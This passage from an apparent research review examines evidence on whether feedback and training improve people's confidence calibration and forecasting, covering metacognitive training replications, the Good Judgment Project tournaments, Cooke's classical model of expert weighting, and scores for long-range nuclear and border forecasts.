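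The ratings also changed meaning. In the first session, people would naturally have used "very low confidence" for a guess, which has a 50% chance of being right on a two-option question. From the second session, the trained group's points depended on a formula that treated "very low confidence" as certainty of being wrong and "low confidence" as a one-in-three chance of being right. Under this formula, people earn the most points by answering "high confidence" when their chance of being right is between 50% and 83%, and "very high confidence" above that. They should almost never use the bottom two ratings, because people rarely choose an option they think is probably wrong.

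Anyone who understood the new rules would therefore have given higher ratings immediately. Rouy and colleagues suggest that this could also have raised measured efficiency, because it may be easier to use two ratings consistently than four. The simulations in the original paper don't rule this out, because they shift all the old ratings up but don't model people using fewer ratings more consistently.

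A reanalysis of the original data supported this suspicion. By the second session, efficiency had already risen more in the trained group than in the control group. From then until the final test, the two groups' changes did not differ significantly, and the evidence favoured no difference by nearly four to one. However, a comparison over all eight training sessions slightly favoured a difference, by 2.5 to 1. The original data alone are therefore not enough to tell whether efficiency kept improving.

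### The replication

Rouy and colleagues then ran the training again without the two changes. People could earn points in all ten sessions, and the formula treated the lowest rating as a 50% chance of being right. The researchers registered their plan in advance, in de Gardelle, Faivre and colleagues, *Role of feedback on metacognitive training*. They would recruit people until the evidence favoured either a training effect or no effect by five to one, up to a maximum of 100 people. They reached that point at the first check, with 18 people. The evidence favoured no effect on efficiency by about six to one, which they describe as moderate. (The paper also prints an F value and a p value for this test, but the two don't match.)

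Carpenter and colleagues found that people's confidence changed most in early sessions and their efficiency in later ones, which looked like gradual learning. The same pattern appeared in the replication even though efficiency did not improve overall, so the timing is poor evidence of learning.

But 18 people is a small sample. The researchers compared them with the original control group, whose members had earned no points in their first session, rather than recruiting a new one. A comparison of this size has a margin of error of about 0.6 standard deviations. A benefit as large as the original 0.68 is therefore unlikely, but the results are compatible with a benefit half that size.

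The first session of the replication was also not a true baseline. To keep the rules constant, the researchers explained the scoring before anyone rated their confidence, then gave people practice trials with feedback on each rating. People also earned points for their confidence during the session. If most of the benefit comes quickly, as it did for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees, these 18 people may have received much of it before the baseline was complete. Their efficiency in the first session was somewhat higher than the original trained group's, but not significantly so (p = .11). Rouy and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency may have reached a ceiling early on.

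The replication is therefore evidence that nine more sessions add little, but it is weaker evidence that feedback on confidence has no effect at all. Stephen Fleming, one of the original researchers, shared the materials and commented on a draft of the paper. His group does not appear to have published a formal reply.

### Does it help to learn which answers were right?

A much larger study, *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022), tested a simpler kind of feedback on 518 people across two experiments. In the first, 443 people judged whether a grid contained more Xs or more Os, and rated their confidence. About half of them learned after each of the 330 trials whether they had been right. Everyone then judged whether a grid contained more red or more blue circles, this time without feedback.

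Feedback did not help people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Average efficiency was 0.73 with feedback and 0.75 without. In the second experiment, 75 people did the X and O task for seven days, 500 trials a day, and the researchers analysed results from 60 of them. Feedback again showed no sign of helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, and the evidence against an improvement was between eight and nine to one.

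Feedback did change how people used the confidence scale. With feedback, people who were better at the task were somewhat more confident than the others (a correlation of 0.27), whereas without it they were no more confident (0.006). This improvement did not carry over to the red and blue circles, where the correlation was close to zero in both groups. Feedback also reduced people's tendency to favour X or O, but that did not carry over either. People who had received feedback continued to answer faster on the new task.

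The lack of transfer is striking because the two tasks were almost identical. But this measure of calibration is a correlation across people, so it can't show whether a whole group was overconfident. If a group had learned to lower every rating by the same amount, its correlation would not have changed.

The study does not directly contradict Carpenter and colleagues, because it used outcome feedback and they gave people scores for their confidence. With nearly 400 people in the main comparison, it provides strong evidence that telling people their results after every answer is not enough to improve discrimination on this kind of task.

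### A more sensitive measure

People may learn to judge their own answers better, and meta-d′/d′ may be too crude to show it. In *Improving metacognitive ability with practice*, Boundy-Singer, Raj G P and colleagues (2024) simulated people whose self-knowledge improved by known amounts over one session. The change in meta-d′/d′ from the first quarter of the session to the last did not correlate with the true change (−0.01). The researchers' own measure, which tracks how erratically a person judges the reliability of what they see, had a correlation of 0.77.

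They applied both measures to 38 people who had earned or lost money depending on their confidence and whether they were right. The typical person improved significantly by the new measure but not by the old one. More frequent feedback seemed to help. Among people who judged the tilt of images at six levels of contrast, the median improvement was 4.90 units when they learned their earnings after each trial, 1.19 when they learned them every 50 trials, and 0.11 when they never did. People in the training experiments by Carpenter and colleagues and by Rouy and colleagues received their points every 27 trials, which may have been too seldom.

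These results come from a short conference paper on six experiments with 46 people in all, or fewer than eight per experiment on average. The simulations also favoured the new measure, because the researchers generated the artificial data with the same model of confidence that the measure is based on. The old measure does worst when there are few trials, so it should do better with the 270 trials in each of the longer training sessions.

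What people learned may also have been specific to the images. People judge images less accurately at low contrast, and someone who learns how much accuracy drops will give better confidence ratings. This would be a real gain in discrimination, like that of Bolger and Önkal-Atay's forecasters who learned to judge how noisy a time series was. But it would not help with a memory task, where there is no contrast to notice. Boundy-Singer and colleagues did not test transfer and list it as an open question.

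### Other recent studies

Some newer studies report benefits that extend beyond the trained material, but these could also come from a confidence shift. In the conference abstract *Fast-tracking improvements of metacognitive assessments of visual working memory*, 78 people tried to remember the colours of six squares or the angles of six bars. After a short session with feedback on one of these tasks, they made fewer high-confidence errors on both. The abstract doesn't mention a control group, and anyone who simply claims high confidence less often will make fewer high-confidence errors.

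Changing people's overall confidence can still affect what they do. In a preregistered experiment in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, people predicted their accuracy on five practice trials and then saw how they had done. Compared with people who did the same trials without predictions or feedback, they predicted their performance with less bias and used reminders in a way that was closer to the best strategy for them. The other group made no predictions, so the benefit may have come from predicting and not from the feedback. Either way, the experiment shows a change in bias, which is different from knowing which particular items one will forget.

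Changing how people give each rating may be more practical than training them beforehand. In *Think twice*, Elosegi, Rahnev and Soto (2023) asked people to reassess their initial confidence and report that this improved their judgements of their own accuracy on a visual task. Like Koriat and colleagues' instruction to write down a reason against an answer, reassessment is done at the time and doesn't rely on a skill learned earlier. An organisation could ask for it on any subject, but would still need to check that it helped there.

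### How much of the claim survives?

The evidence that feedback can improve discrimination is mixed, even for a single task. The original improvement in efficiency may have come from a change in the rewards and the rating scale. The study that tried to remove those problems was small and may have started too late to detect a fast improvement. The most promising newer result depends on a measure that other groups have not yet tested in a training study. Some people can plausibly learn to judge their answers better on a task where they get frequent feedback on their confidence, but this is not certain enough to rely on.

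There is even less evidence that such an improvement carries over to a different kind of task. Of the studies described here, only Carpenter and colleagues found a gain in efficiency and then tested whether it carried over to a different mental ability, but their data were inconclusive. In research on younger people, *Repeated Feedback Can Benefit Seven-Year-old's Uncertainty Monitoring in a Memory Task* found only one earlier study of feedback on confidence that had tested transfer to an independent task, and its participants were adolescents.

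Untrained people's discrimination on one task correlates modestly with their discrimination on others, but that doesn't establish whether training transfers. Even if a general ability helps people judge their answers in many fields, practice might improve only the part of their judgement specific to the task. In the same way, a tennis player can improve their serve without getting stronger, even though strength helps in many sports.

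A better experiment would randomly assign new participants to receive feedback either on every confidence rating or only on their performance. It would measure both groups under the same rating rules before giving any feedback. It would also need a transfer task on which people's accuracy differed from their accuracy in training, so that a shift in confidence could not be mistaken for self-knowledge.

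## What did the forecasting tournaments show about training?

Most of the trainers described so far tried to change how people rate their own confidence. In a series of forecasting tournaments, researchers instead taught people how to estimate the chance of an event, then scored their forecasts of world politics for most of a year. The tournaments had far more participants than most laboratory studies, and the researchers chose at random who received the training.

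The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournaments. Five university-based teams competed to supply the most accurate daily probabilities. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley ran one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. Moore and colleagues, who were members of that team, report that after two years the project was far enough ahead for IARPA to stop funding the other four.

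### The questions and the scoring

The project ran four tournaments between September 2011 and May 2015, each lasting eight to ten months. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that forecasters saw between 100 and 150 questions a year. They estimated, for example, the chance that Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date, or that Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope. IARPA tried to leave out events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Forecasters could look up anything they liked and change their forecasts until a question closed.

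The project used the original form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every outcome. On a yes-or-no question, this gives twice the score of the formula given earlier, so saying 50% every time scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. A forecast stood until the person changed it, and the person's score for a question was the average of their daily scores.

People also chose which questions to answer, so someone who picked easy ones would have a low score without being a good forecaster. Chang and colleagues therefore tested for differences using scores that compared each person with everyone else who had answered the same question.

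### What the researchers taught

In the project's first year, forecasters took a course in probability, a course in building scenarios, or neither (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each course took about 45 minutes online and included questions to check understanding. Forecasters could return to the material at any time during the year.

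The probability course mainly taught people to start from the base rate, which is how often an event happens in a set of similar cases (the comparison class). Chang and colleagues illustrate this with the US intelligence agencies' judgement, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq very probably had weapons of mass destruction. They found no record that analysts had considered how common such weapons were. By their count, 8 of 194 countries had or were suspected of having nuclear weapons (about 4%), 26 had some weapon of mass destruction (13%), and in the Middle East 3 of 18 did (17%). An analyst could have gone above 17% because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, but reaching near certainty should have taken strong evidence.

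Forecasters also learned to average estimates from several sources, such as polls, statistical models and expert panels, because errors in different directions partly cancel out. They learned to change a forecast in proportion to how much the news revealed. The researchers explained the difference between calibration and discrimination, since a low Brier score requires both. They warned people about excessive caution as well as overconfidence, which makes their course more balanced than the one the Canadian analysts took. The forecasters' course also included a short knowledge test on which people rated their confidence and then saw how accurate they had been.

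One question from the first year shows how a forecaster might apply these lessons and still score badly. On 1 September 2011, IARPA asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed without a death. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A constant forecast of 15% would have scored about the same as the trained teams, and one of 19% about the same as the untrained individuals. The trained teams' forecast may still have been more sensible, so the researchers needed many questions to judge the training.

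The scenario course taught people to question their assumptions, identify the main causes, imagine the best and worst cases, and check that their probabilities added up. The project combined the two courses in the second year. In the third year, it added a politics module on powerful individuals, the rules of institutions and unlikely shocks, and revised the probability lessons after watching what the best forecasters did. The fourth year's course was much the same.

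### The gains in each year

Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained forecasters who had answered more than 30 questions in a year. The group sizes suggest that these forecasters worked alone, not in the project's teams.

| Year | Training | People | Mean Brier score | Gain over untrained group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 152 | 0.42 | |
| 1 | Probability | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenarios | 113 | 0.38 | 11% |
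| 2 | None | 194 | 0.39 | |
| 2 | Combined | 205 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | None | 116 | 0.34 | |
| 3 | Combined, with politics | 97 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | None | 131 | 0.38 | |
| 4 | Combined, with politics | 102 | 0.35 | 7% |

Chang and colleagues' abstract reports gains of 6 to 11%, but the gain in the second year was 12%. Their tables consistently show the trained group ahead, so they seem to have swapped the two groups in their text on the fourth year, which gives the untrained group the better score.

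The difference was statistically significant in every year but not large. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always gave 54% to the eventual outcome would score 0.42, and someone who always gave it 56% would score about 0.38. The gain was roughly half a standard deviation of individuals' scores in the first two years and 0.3 in the last two. Waiting for news helped much more. Mellers and colleagues report that in the first year, untrained people working alone scored 0.44 on forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.31 on those made in its last.

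Other methods also helped the project win. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit training with an advantage of about 10%, and give similar figures for recruiting better forecasters and for having people work together or trade in prediction markets. Better statistical methods for combining forecasts added about 35%. In the second year, untrained people working alone were much less accurate than everyone else, so training helped people working alone more than it helped people in teams.

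Many forecasters returned from one year to the next, and those who stayed may have been unusually keen, so newcomers provide a cleaner comparison. Trained newcomers scored 10% better than untrained ones in the second year, 3% better in the third and 7% better in the fourth. None of these differences was significant on its own (p = .07, .30 and .06), but combining the three p values gives about .006, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

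The rule that people had to answer more than 30 questions is a more serious worry. The project began the first year with an average of 177 people in each group. If the three groups in the table started at about that size, the rule and dropouts together removed 14% of the untrained forecasters but about a third of the trained ones. The trained forecasters who remained might have been more diligent than the untrained ones. But Mellers and colleagues analysed nearly all of the first year's 1,593 forecasters, including those in teams, and still found a clear benefit from training. The rule therefore can't explain the whole effect, though it may have made the effect look larger or smaller.

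The evidence suggests that trained forecasters did not do better just because the course made them try harder. The untrained group took no substitute course, which left that possibility open, but in the fourth year trained forecasters reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and explaining their reasons, compared with 4.1 hours for the untrained, a difference that was not significant.

### Better calibration or better discrimination?

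Moore and colleagues measured overconfidence in the first three years. They took the outcome each forecaster thought most likely and compared the probability the forecaster gave it with how often such outcomes happened. They included everyone who made at least one valid forecast.

| Forecasters | Mean confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
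| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training halved the overconfidence of people who worked alone. Their confidence fell by 1.4 points and their accuracy rose by 0.8, so a little under two thirds of the change came from lower confidence. Overconfidence fell by about as much in teams, but that reduction was not statistically significant.

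Across all four groups, overconfidence was about 2 or 3 percentage points. The abstract gives 3%, but the text reports average confidence of 65.4% and accuracy of 63.3%, a difference of 2.1 points. Overconfidence was much greater when people said they were completely certain, as they did in 7.8% of their forecasts. Only 84% of those forecasts came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made at 95% confidence. This drop in accuracy appeared with and without training. Mellers and colleagues attribute it to a failure to update, because forecasts of 100% made early in a question's life were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made near the end.

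Judging by these figures, lower confidence probably accounts for at most a tenth of the gain in accuracy from training. Under the rule given earlier, someone who is overconfident by 4.3 points and lowers every rating by 1.4 points improves their Brier score by 2 × 0.014 × 0.043 − 0.014², or about 0.001. That is 0.002 on the tournament's doubled scale, where trained forecasters beat untrained ones by between 0.02 and 0.05. Even replacing every forecast of 100% with a perfectly calibrated 84% would have gained only about 0.004.

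Among people working alone, overconfidence varied about as much with training as without it (a standard deviation of 9.7 points compared with 9.4), so these averages probably don't hide improvements in individual calibration. Most of the gain must therefore have come from discrimination.

Mellers and colleagues tested the two components of the Brier score separately, using the first two years of data. Training improved discrimination in both years (p < .001 for each). Its effect on calibration was borderline, with p = .04 in the first year. For the second year they report p < .05, but their F value corresponds to about p = .052. They do not say how much each component contributed to the improvement in accuracy.

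This is nearly the opposite of the laboratory result, where feedback about confidence improved calibration but did not change discrimination. The difference makes sense because the tournament course taught people to look up information about the event itself, such as how often incumbent presidents lose elections, while the laboratory feedback taught people about their own confidence, for example that it was usually too high. In this respect the tournament course resembles Stone and Opel's art history lecture, except that the people who took the course became slightly less overconfident.

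As with the art students, better discrimination need not mean better self-knowledge. Trained forecasters may simply have had better estimates to report.

Part of the benefit may have come from more frequent updating. Trained people made more forecasts per question than untrained people in all four years (1.58 compared with 1.35 in the first year), and later forecasts can draw on more news. Chang and colleagues estimate that extra updating explained 0.02 of the 0.10 to 0.13 difference in standardised scores in the first year. They also say that updating helped to explain the effect of training in three of the four years, but the results they report support this only for the first and, less clearly, the third. Mellers and colleagues found that the benefit of training remained after they allowed for how often people updated and when they first answered. In the first year, the benefit was already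 visible in forecasts made during a question's first week.

### Which lessons helped?

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the ten principles they had used to explain a forecast. Chang and colleagues compared the scores of the forecasts that went with each explanation.

| Principle ticked | Explanations | Mean score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
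| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Choosing where to spend effort | 330 | 0.26 |
| Powerful people and their preferences | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Hunting for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Wildcards and accidents | 400 | 0.40 |
| Adjusting and updating | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Norms and rules of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other people's perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortem of earlier forecasts | 88 | 1.04 |
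| No principle ticked | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Untrained group (no boxes to tick) | 6,622 | 0.49 |

Using comparison classes was associated with by far the best scores, and it was the only principle significantly associated with better forecasts when all ten were analyzed together. Post-mortems and other people's perspectives were associated with worse forecasts.

The table doesn't show that trainers should teach comparison classes and drop the rest, because a principle can be associated with poor scores without causing them. People usually carry out a post-mortem after a forecast has gone badly, so the poor score probably came before the post-mortem and did not result from it. Similarly, trained forecasters who ticked no boxes scored better than those who ticked at least one (0.37 compared with 0.42), but this doesn't show that using the principles makes forecasts worse.

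Forecasts that used comparison classes may have scored well because of the questions they addressed. Forecasters can easily find a base rate for whether a head of government will lose office within three months, and the answer is usually no. A base rate for whether two particular governments will sign an unusual agreement is much harder to find. If people mostly used comparison classes where history provided a clear answer, those forecasts would have scored well even if the forecasters had reasoned in some other way. The people who reported using comparison classes may also have been better forecasters in general. Finally, Chang and colleagues treated all the explanations as independent, although many came from the same people, so the significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence.

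Chang and colleagues recognise that the principles may work together and propose testing them one at a time. An experimenter could teach comparison classes to one randomly chosen group and updating to another, then compare their scores on the same questions.

In the year-by-year results, the gains from training were smaller after the project added the module on politics than before. The questions and many of the forecasters had also changed, so this doesn't show that the module did harm, but the benefits of training clearly did not depend on it.

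### How far did the training carry over?

The course was general, at least in its first two years, and the questions covered many subjects. Tetlock and colleagues mention oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. Nobody could have learned enough about all of these in 45 minutes, so the forecasters must have applied general methods to subjects the course had not taught. By contrast, the students in Babadimas and colleagues' study showed no reliable benefit when they moved from general knowledge to petroleum engineering.

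Subject expertise also seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Forecasters rated how much they knew about each question, and Moore and colleagues found that these ratings had little connection with accuracy or calibration. People may be poor judges of their own expertise, so this is weaker evidence than a test of their knowledge would be.

Still, little about the task changed except the subject. People estimated the probability that a political or economic event would happen by a certain date, with time to do research and a public score at the end. The project designed its course to win this tournament. Its results provide little evidence about whether the training would help a person give a range for an unknown quantity or answer from memory. The researchers also did not report whether the benefit was as large for oil prices as for elections.

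The freedom to choose questions makes the inference to other subjects even weaker. Comparing forecasters only with others who answered the same question corrects for how hard the question was, but not for how well it suited the forecaster. Suppose Eva follows African elections closely and beats the average score on those questions by 0.10, but is average on other subjects. If a tenth of the questions are about African elections and she answers everything, her overall advantage is 0.01. If she answers only the election questions, her advantage is 0.10, which is twice the largest gain from training, even though her judgement is the same in both cases.

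The project's rules encouraged such choices. Anyone working alone who skipped a question received the median score of the others in their group, so they had reason to answer only when they expected to beat that score. The researchers left these substitute scores out of their analyses. The rule applied to both trained and untrained people, but trained people attempted fewer questions in the first year and may have been choosier. In the third year, the project added explicit advice to the course to look for questions on which one had an advantage. That advice can't explain the larger gains in the first two years. But researchers would have to assign the questions to find out whether the training helps people on subjects they would rather avoid.

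The forecasters were also an unusual group. They had at least a bachelor's degree, nearly two thirds had studied beyond it, and they worked several hours a week for $150 to $250 a year. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, report that the 743 people in one analysis were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. Within this group, ability made little difference to how much people gained from training. Chang and colleagues found a sign that it mattered only in the first year, when less able forecasters gained more from the scenario course. This is mildly encouraging for organisations with a broader range of staff, but it doesn't show how training would affect people with no interest in forecasting.

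### Did the benefit last?

Moore and colleagues found that training reduced overconfidence by about as much at the end of a forecasting year as at the beginning. The test ran much longer than those in most laboratory studies, and it used questions that people had never seen in training. But forecasters could reread the course at any time and saw their Brier scores throughout the year, so the study doesn't show whether the benefit would have lasted without those reminders.

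Forecasters in their second or third year of the tournament were no better calibrated than newcomers, and Chang and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from having taken part before. This fits poorly with the theory that weather forecasters and bridge players are well calibrated because they get quick, clear and repeated feedback. The tournament provided that kind of feedback, though often after a delay of weeks or months, and forecasters were already well calibrated at the start. Moore and colleagues suggest that people may have learned from experience while forgetting some of their training, so that the two effects cancelled out, but they describe this as speculation.

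Training also doesn't explain most of the forecasters' good calibration. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by only 4 points. Moore and colleagues report an average of 9 points in earlier research, and 12 for the political experts in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*. The tournament differed from those studies in several ways that affected trained and untrained forecasters alike. They had to give a probability to every possible outcome, they knew they would be scored, and most questions closed within months. When Tetlock's experts forecast short-term events outside their own field, they were also overconfident by only about 3 points. An organisation that copied the course but not the scoring might get much less accurate forecasts than the project did.

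### Teaching a rule instead of a correction

Looking for a comparison class is a rule for forming an estimate, whereas "subtract 15 points" is a correction to an existing estimate. Unlike the correction, the rule does not depend on how overconfident the person is. A doctor can ask how many patients with a certain cough have pneumonia, and an engineer can ask how many similar projects finished on time, without knowing whether they tend to be overconfident.

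Other research on teaching people to reason about probability fits this distinction. Chang and colleagues review it and conclude that telling people about a bias is the cheapest and least effective method. Teaching people to forecast from a comparison class, for instance, reduces their neglect of base rates more than pointing out the neglect does. They also cite research on statistical training, including Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) on everyday problems, as evidence that longer education improves reasoning about probability. In Lehman and Nisbett's (1990) study of undergraduates, improvement correlated only weakly (0.16) with scores on a college entrance test, so the benefit was not confined to the most able.

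In studies of whole courses, students usually choose what to study, and those who choose statistics may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect how their reasoning develops. The tournaments avoided this problem through random assignment, but their questions covered only politics and economics. The business students who forecast college football games after a short course were tested similarly outside politics, but without random assignment.

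A stronger experiment would randomly assign people to the course and then give everyone the same questions in politics, medicine and engineering. If the rule about comparison classes explains the benefit, trained people should have the largest advantage in subjects with good records of similar cases, and little advantage on events with no close precedent, whatever the subject.

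## Can a record on settled questions vouch for judgements that cannot yet be checked?

The Good Judgment Project could score its forecasters because most of its questions closed within months. Governments also want probabilities for outcomes that nobody can check in time, such as how much the ice sheets will melt this century or whether there will be a nuclear war by 2100. A common solution is to test people on questions with known answers and trust those who do well.

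### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke and two colleagues published the basis of his "classical model" in 1988. Analysts have since used it to combine experts' estimates on subjects such as volcanic hazards and foodborne disease. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that such estimates are hard to validate because organisations turn to experts when other data do not exist, so they can't easily measure how accurate the experts were.

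The model addresses this by adding seed questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers when they respond, but the analyst does or soon will. For each question, an expert typically gives three figures, chosen so that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 5% chance of being above the highest. The lowest and highest figures therefore form a 90% range.

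The analyst first scores calibration, which Cooke calls "statistical accuracy". If an expert is calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much through bad luck:

Statistical accuracy = P(χ² ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

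Here N is the number of seed questions, pᵢ is the expected share for each of the four parts, sᵢ is the share that fell there, and χ² follows the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Very wide ranges can be accurate but useless, so the analyst also scores how informative they are, using Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / wᵢ), where wᵢ is the fraction of the scale that part i covers. The scale extends slightly beyond all the experts' figures and the true value. If the scale runs from 0 to 100 and an expert's middle figure is 50, a range from 25 to 75 scores 0.37, one from 40 to 60 scores 1.15, and one from 45 to 55 scores 1.76.

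Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, and those three scores are their averages.

| Expert | True values below range | In lower part | In upper part | Above range | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 41% |
| Hana | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.31 | 1.15 | 0.36 | 59% |
| Greg | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

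The analyst drops anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff and weights the others in proportion to the product of their two scores. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined answer the best score on the seed questions. Suppose this cutoff excludes only Greg, whose ranges missed six of the ten true values.

The analyst then applies the weights to the question of interest. If Fay's answers imply a 30% chance that a glacier will vanish by 2100, Hana's imply 10% and Greg's imply 1%, the weighted average is 18%. A simple average would be 14%.

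Luck can affect the weights a lot. If one of the true values in the upper part of Hana's ranges had fallen below its range instead, her statistical accuracy would have been 0.10 and her weight 32%. A perfectly calibrated expert would score 0.31 or less nearly a third of the time, so Hana's score is not good evidence that she is worse calibrated than Fay. Greg's score is too low to attribute to luck.

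The model doesn't adjust anyone's probabilities, unlike the correction formulas that Lichtenstein and colleagues warned about. It assumes only that the experts who do best on the seed questions will also be among the best on the questions of interest. This is weaker than assuming that their calibration will stay the same. But weights can't correct an error that all the experts share, so the model helps little if everyone is overconfident about the glacier.

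### Testing the weights on held-out questions

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They report elsewhere that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. In 32 of the 33 studies, weighting experts by performance gave a better combined score than weighting them equally. But this comparison used the same seed questions that had been used to set the weights, which favoured performance weighting.

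A fairer test is to set the weights on some of the seed questions and score them on the rest. Robert Clemen held out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, a result that chance could explain. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. (These summaries of the critics' work come from Colson and Cooke, and Cooke invented the model.)

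Cooke objects that holding out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weights, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst holds out one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. Holding out a head likewise gives that head a probability of only 32%. The bias is real, but two experts who are equally wrong in opposite directions are an extreme case, so the example doesn't show how much the bias affected the actual studies.

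Justin Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) divided the seed questions in every possible way, using one part to set the weights and the other to test them. Performance weights did better overall in 45 of their 62 studies. Colson and Cooke corrected some errors in the Eggstaff group's program and ran it on the 33 newer studies. When they set the weights on 80% of the seed questions, performance weights did better on the remaining 20% in 26 of the 33. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand.

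However, performance weighting had a much smaller advantage on held-out questions. Its combined score was typically 1.4 times that of equal weighting, compared with 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights. The remaining advantage came entirely from narrower answers, which were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but only about three quarters as statistically accurate. Colson and Cooke consider this loss of accuracy small, because the scores of individual experts on one panel often differ by a factor of thousands. Even so, choosing experts partly for their calibration did not produce better-calibrated answers than averaging everyone's.

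The test sets were also tiny. About half of the studies had ten seed questions, which left two for each test. Averaging over many divisions of the same ten questions makes the result more stable but doesn't add new questions. In a study labelled San Diego, performance weights did better than equal weights on the full set of seed questions but worse on held-out ones, whatever the size of the test set.

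More importantly, held-out seed questions are still checkable, so cross-validation can show only that experts who do well on some seed questions do well on others that the same analyst chose from the same field. They may do worse on the questions of interest, whose answers, as Colson and Cooke acknowledge, researchers rarely observe. A volcanologist, for example, may be good at predicting next month's gas readings because she has seen hundreds of them, yet have no experience of the kind of eruption that worries the government.

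### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Some questions that cannot be checked now can be checked later, but few old forecasts are suitable for scoring. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that their wording is often too imprecise and that the necessary data may no longer be available.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored some forecasts that Tetlock had collected for his research on political experts. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers classed people as experts if they had worked or written on the subject, and compared them with well-educated generalists.

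*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the same researchers' reply to commentators, also reports AUC. The Brier scores below use the formula given at the start, not the tournaments' doubled version.

| Subject and forecaster | Brier score, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | AUC, 5 years | AUC, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
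| Nuclear weapons, always stating the actual rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Borders, always stating the actual rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Accuracy fell as people forecast further ahead, and it fell much faster for borders than for nuclear weapons. Experts did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but no better on borders. Tetlock and colleagues adopt an explanation from one of the commentators, Daniel Treisman. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, so an expert can check for them. Borders change for many different reasons, and knowing about one dispute may not help much with another.

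These scores make long-range forecasting look easier than it is. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and concede that they asked easy questions about a calm period. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, so anyone who predicted this in 1997 got credit at all three horizons. Only one of the events behind the 25-year nuclear scores happened more than ten years after the forecast: North Korea's 2006 test, forecast in 1988. The scores therefore show that experts could identify countries that were already close to a bomb and others that would stay without one, but they are weak evidence that anyone could foresee a change 20 years away.

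The 1997 group also estimated the risk that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Experts on proliferation gave an average of 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, compared with 13% and 18% among the others. No one used one in either period, so the experts scored better. Trusting the experts more on the strength of this record would make almost no difference to the forecasts for the periods that have not ended yet, because the two groups gave almost the same estimates for 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%).

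A good record on nuclear war is also weak evidence of good judgement. If the risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a war. And if a war had broken out, the experts would have scored worse than the others, even if their estimates had been reasonable given what they knew.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

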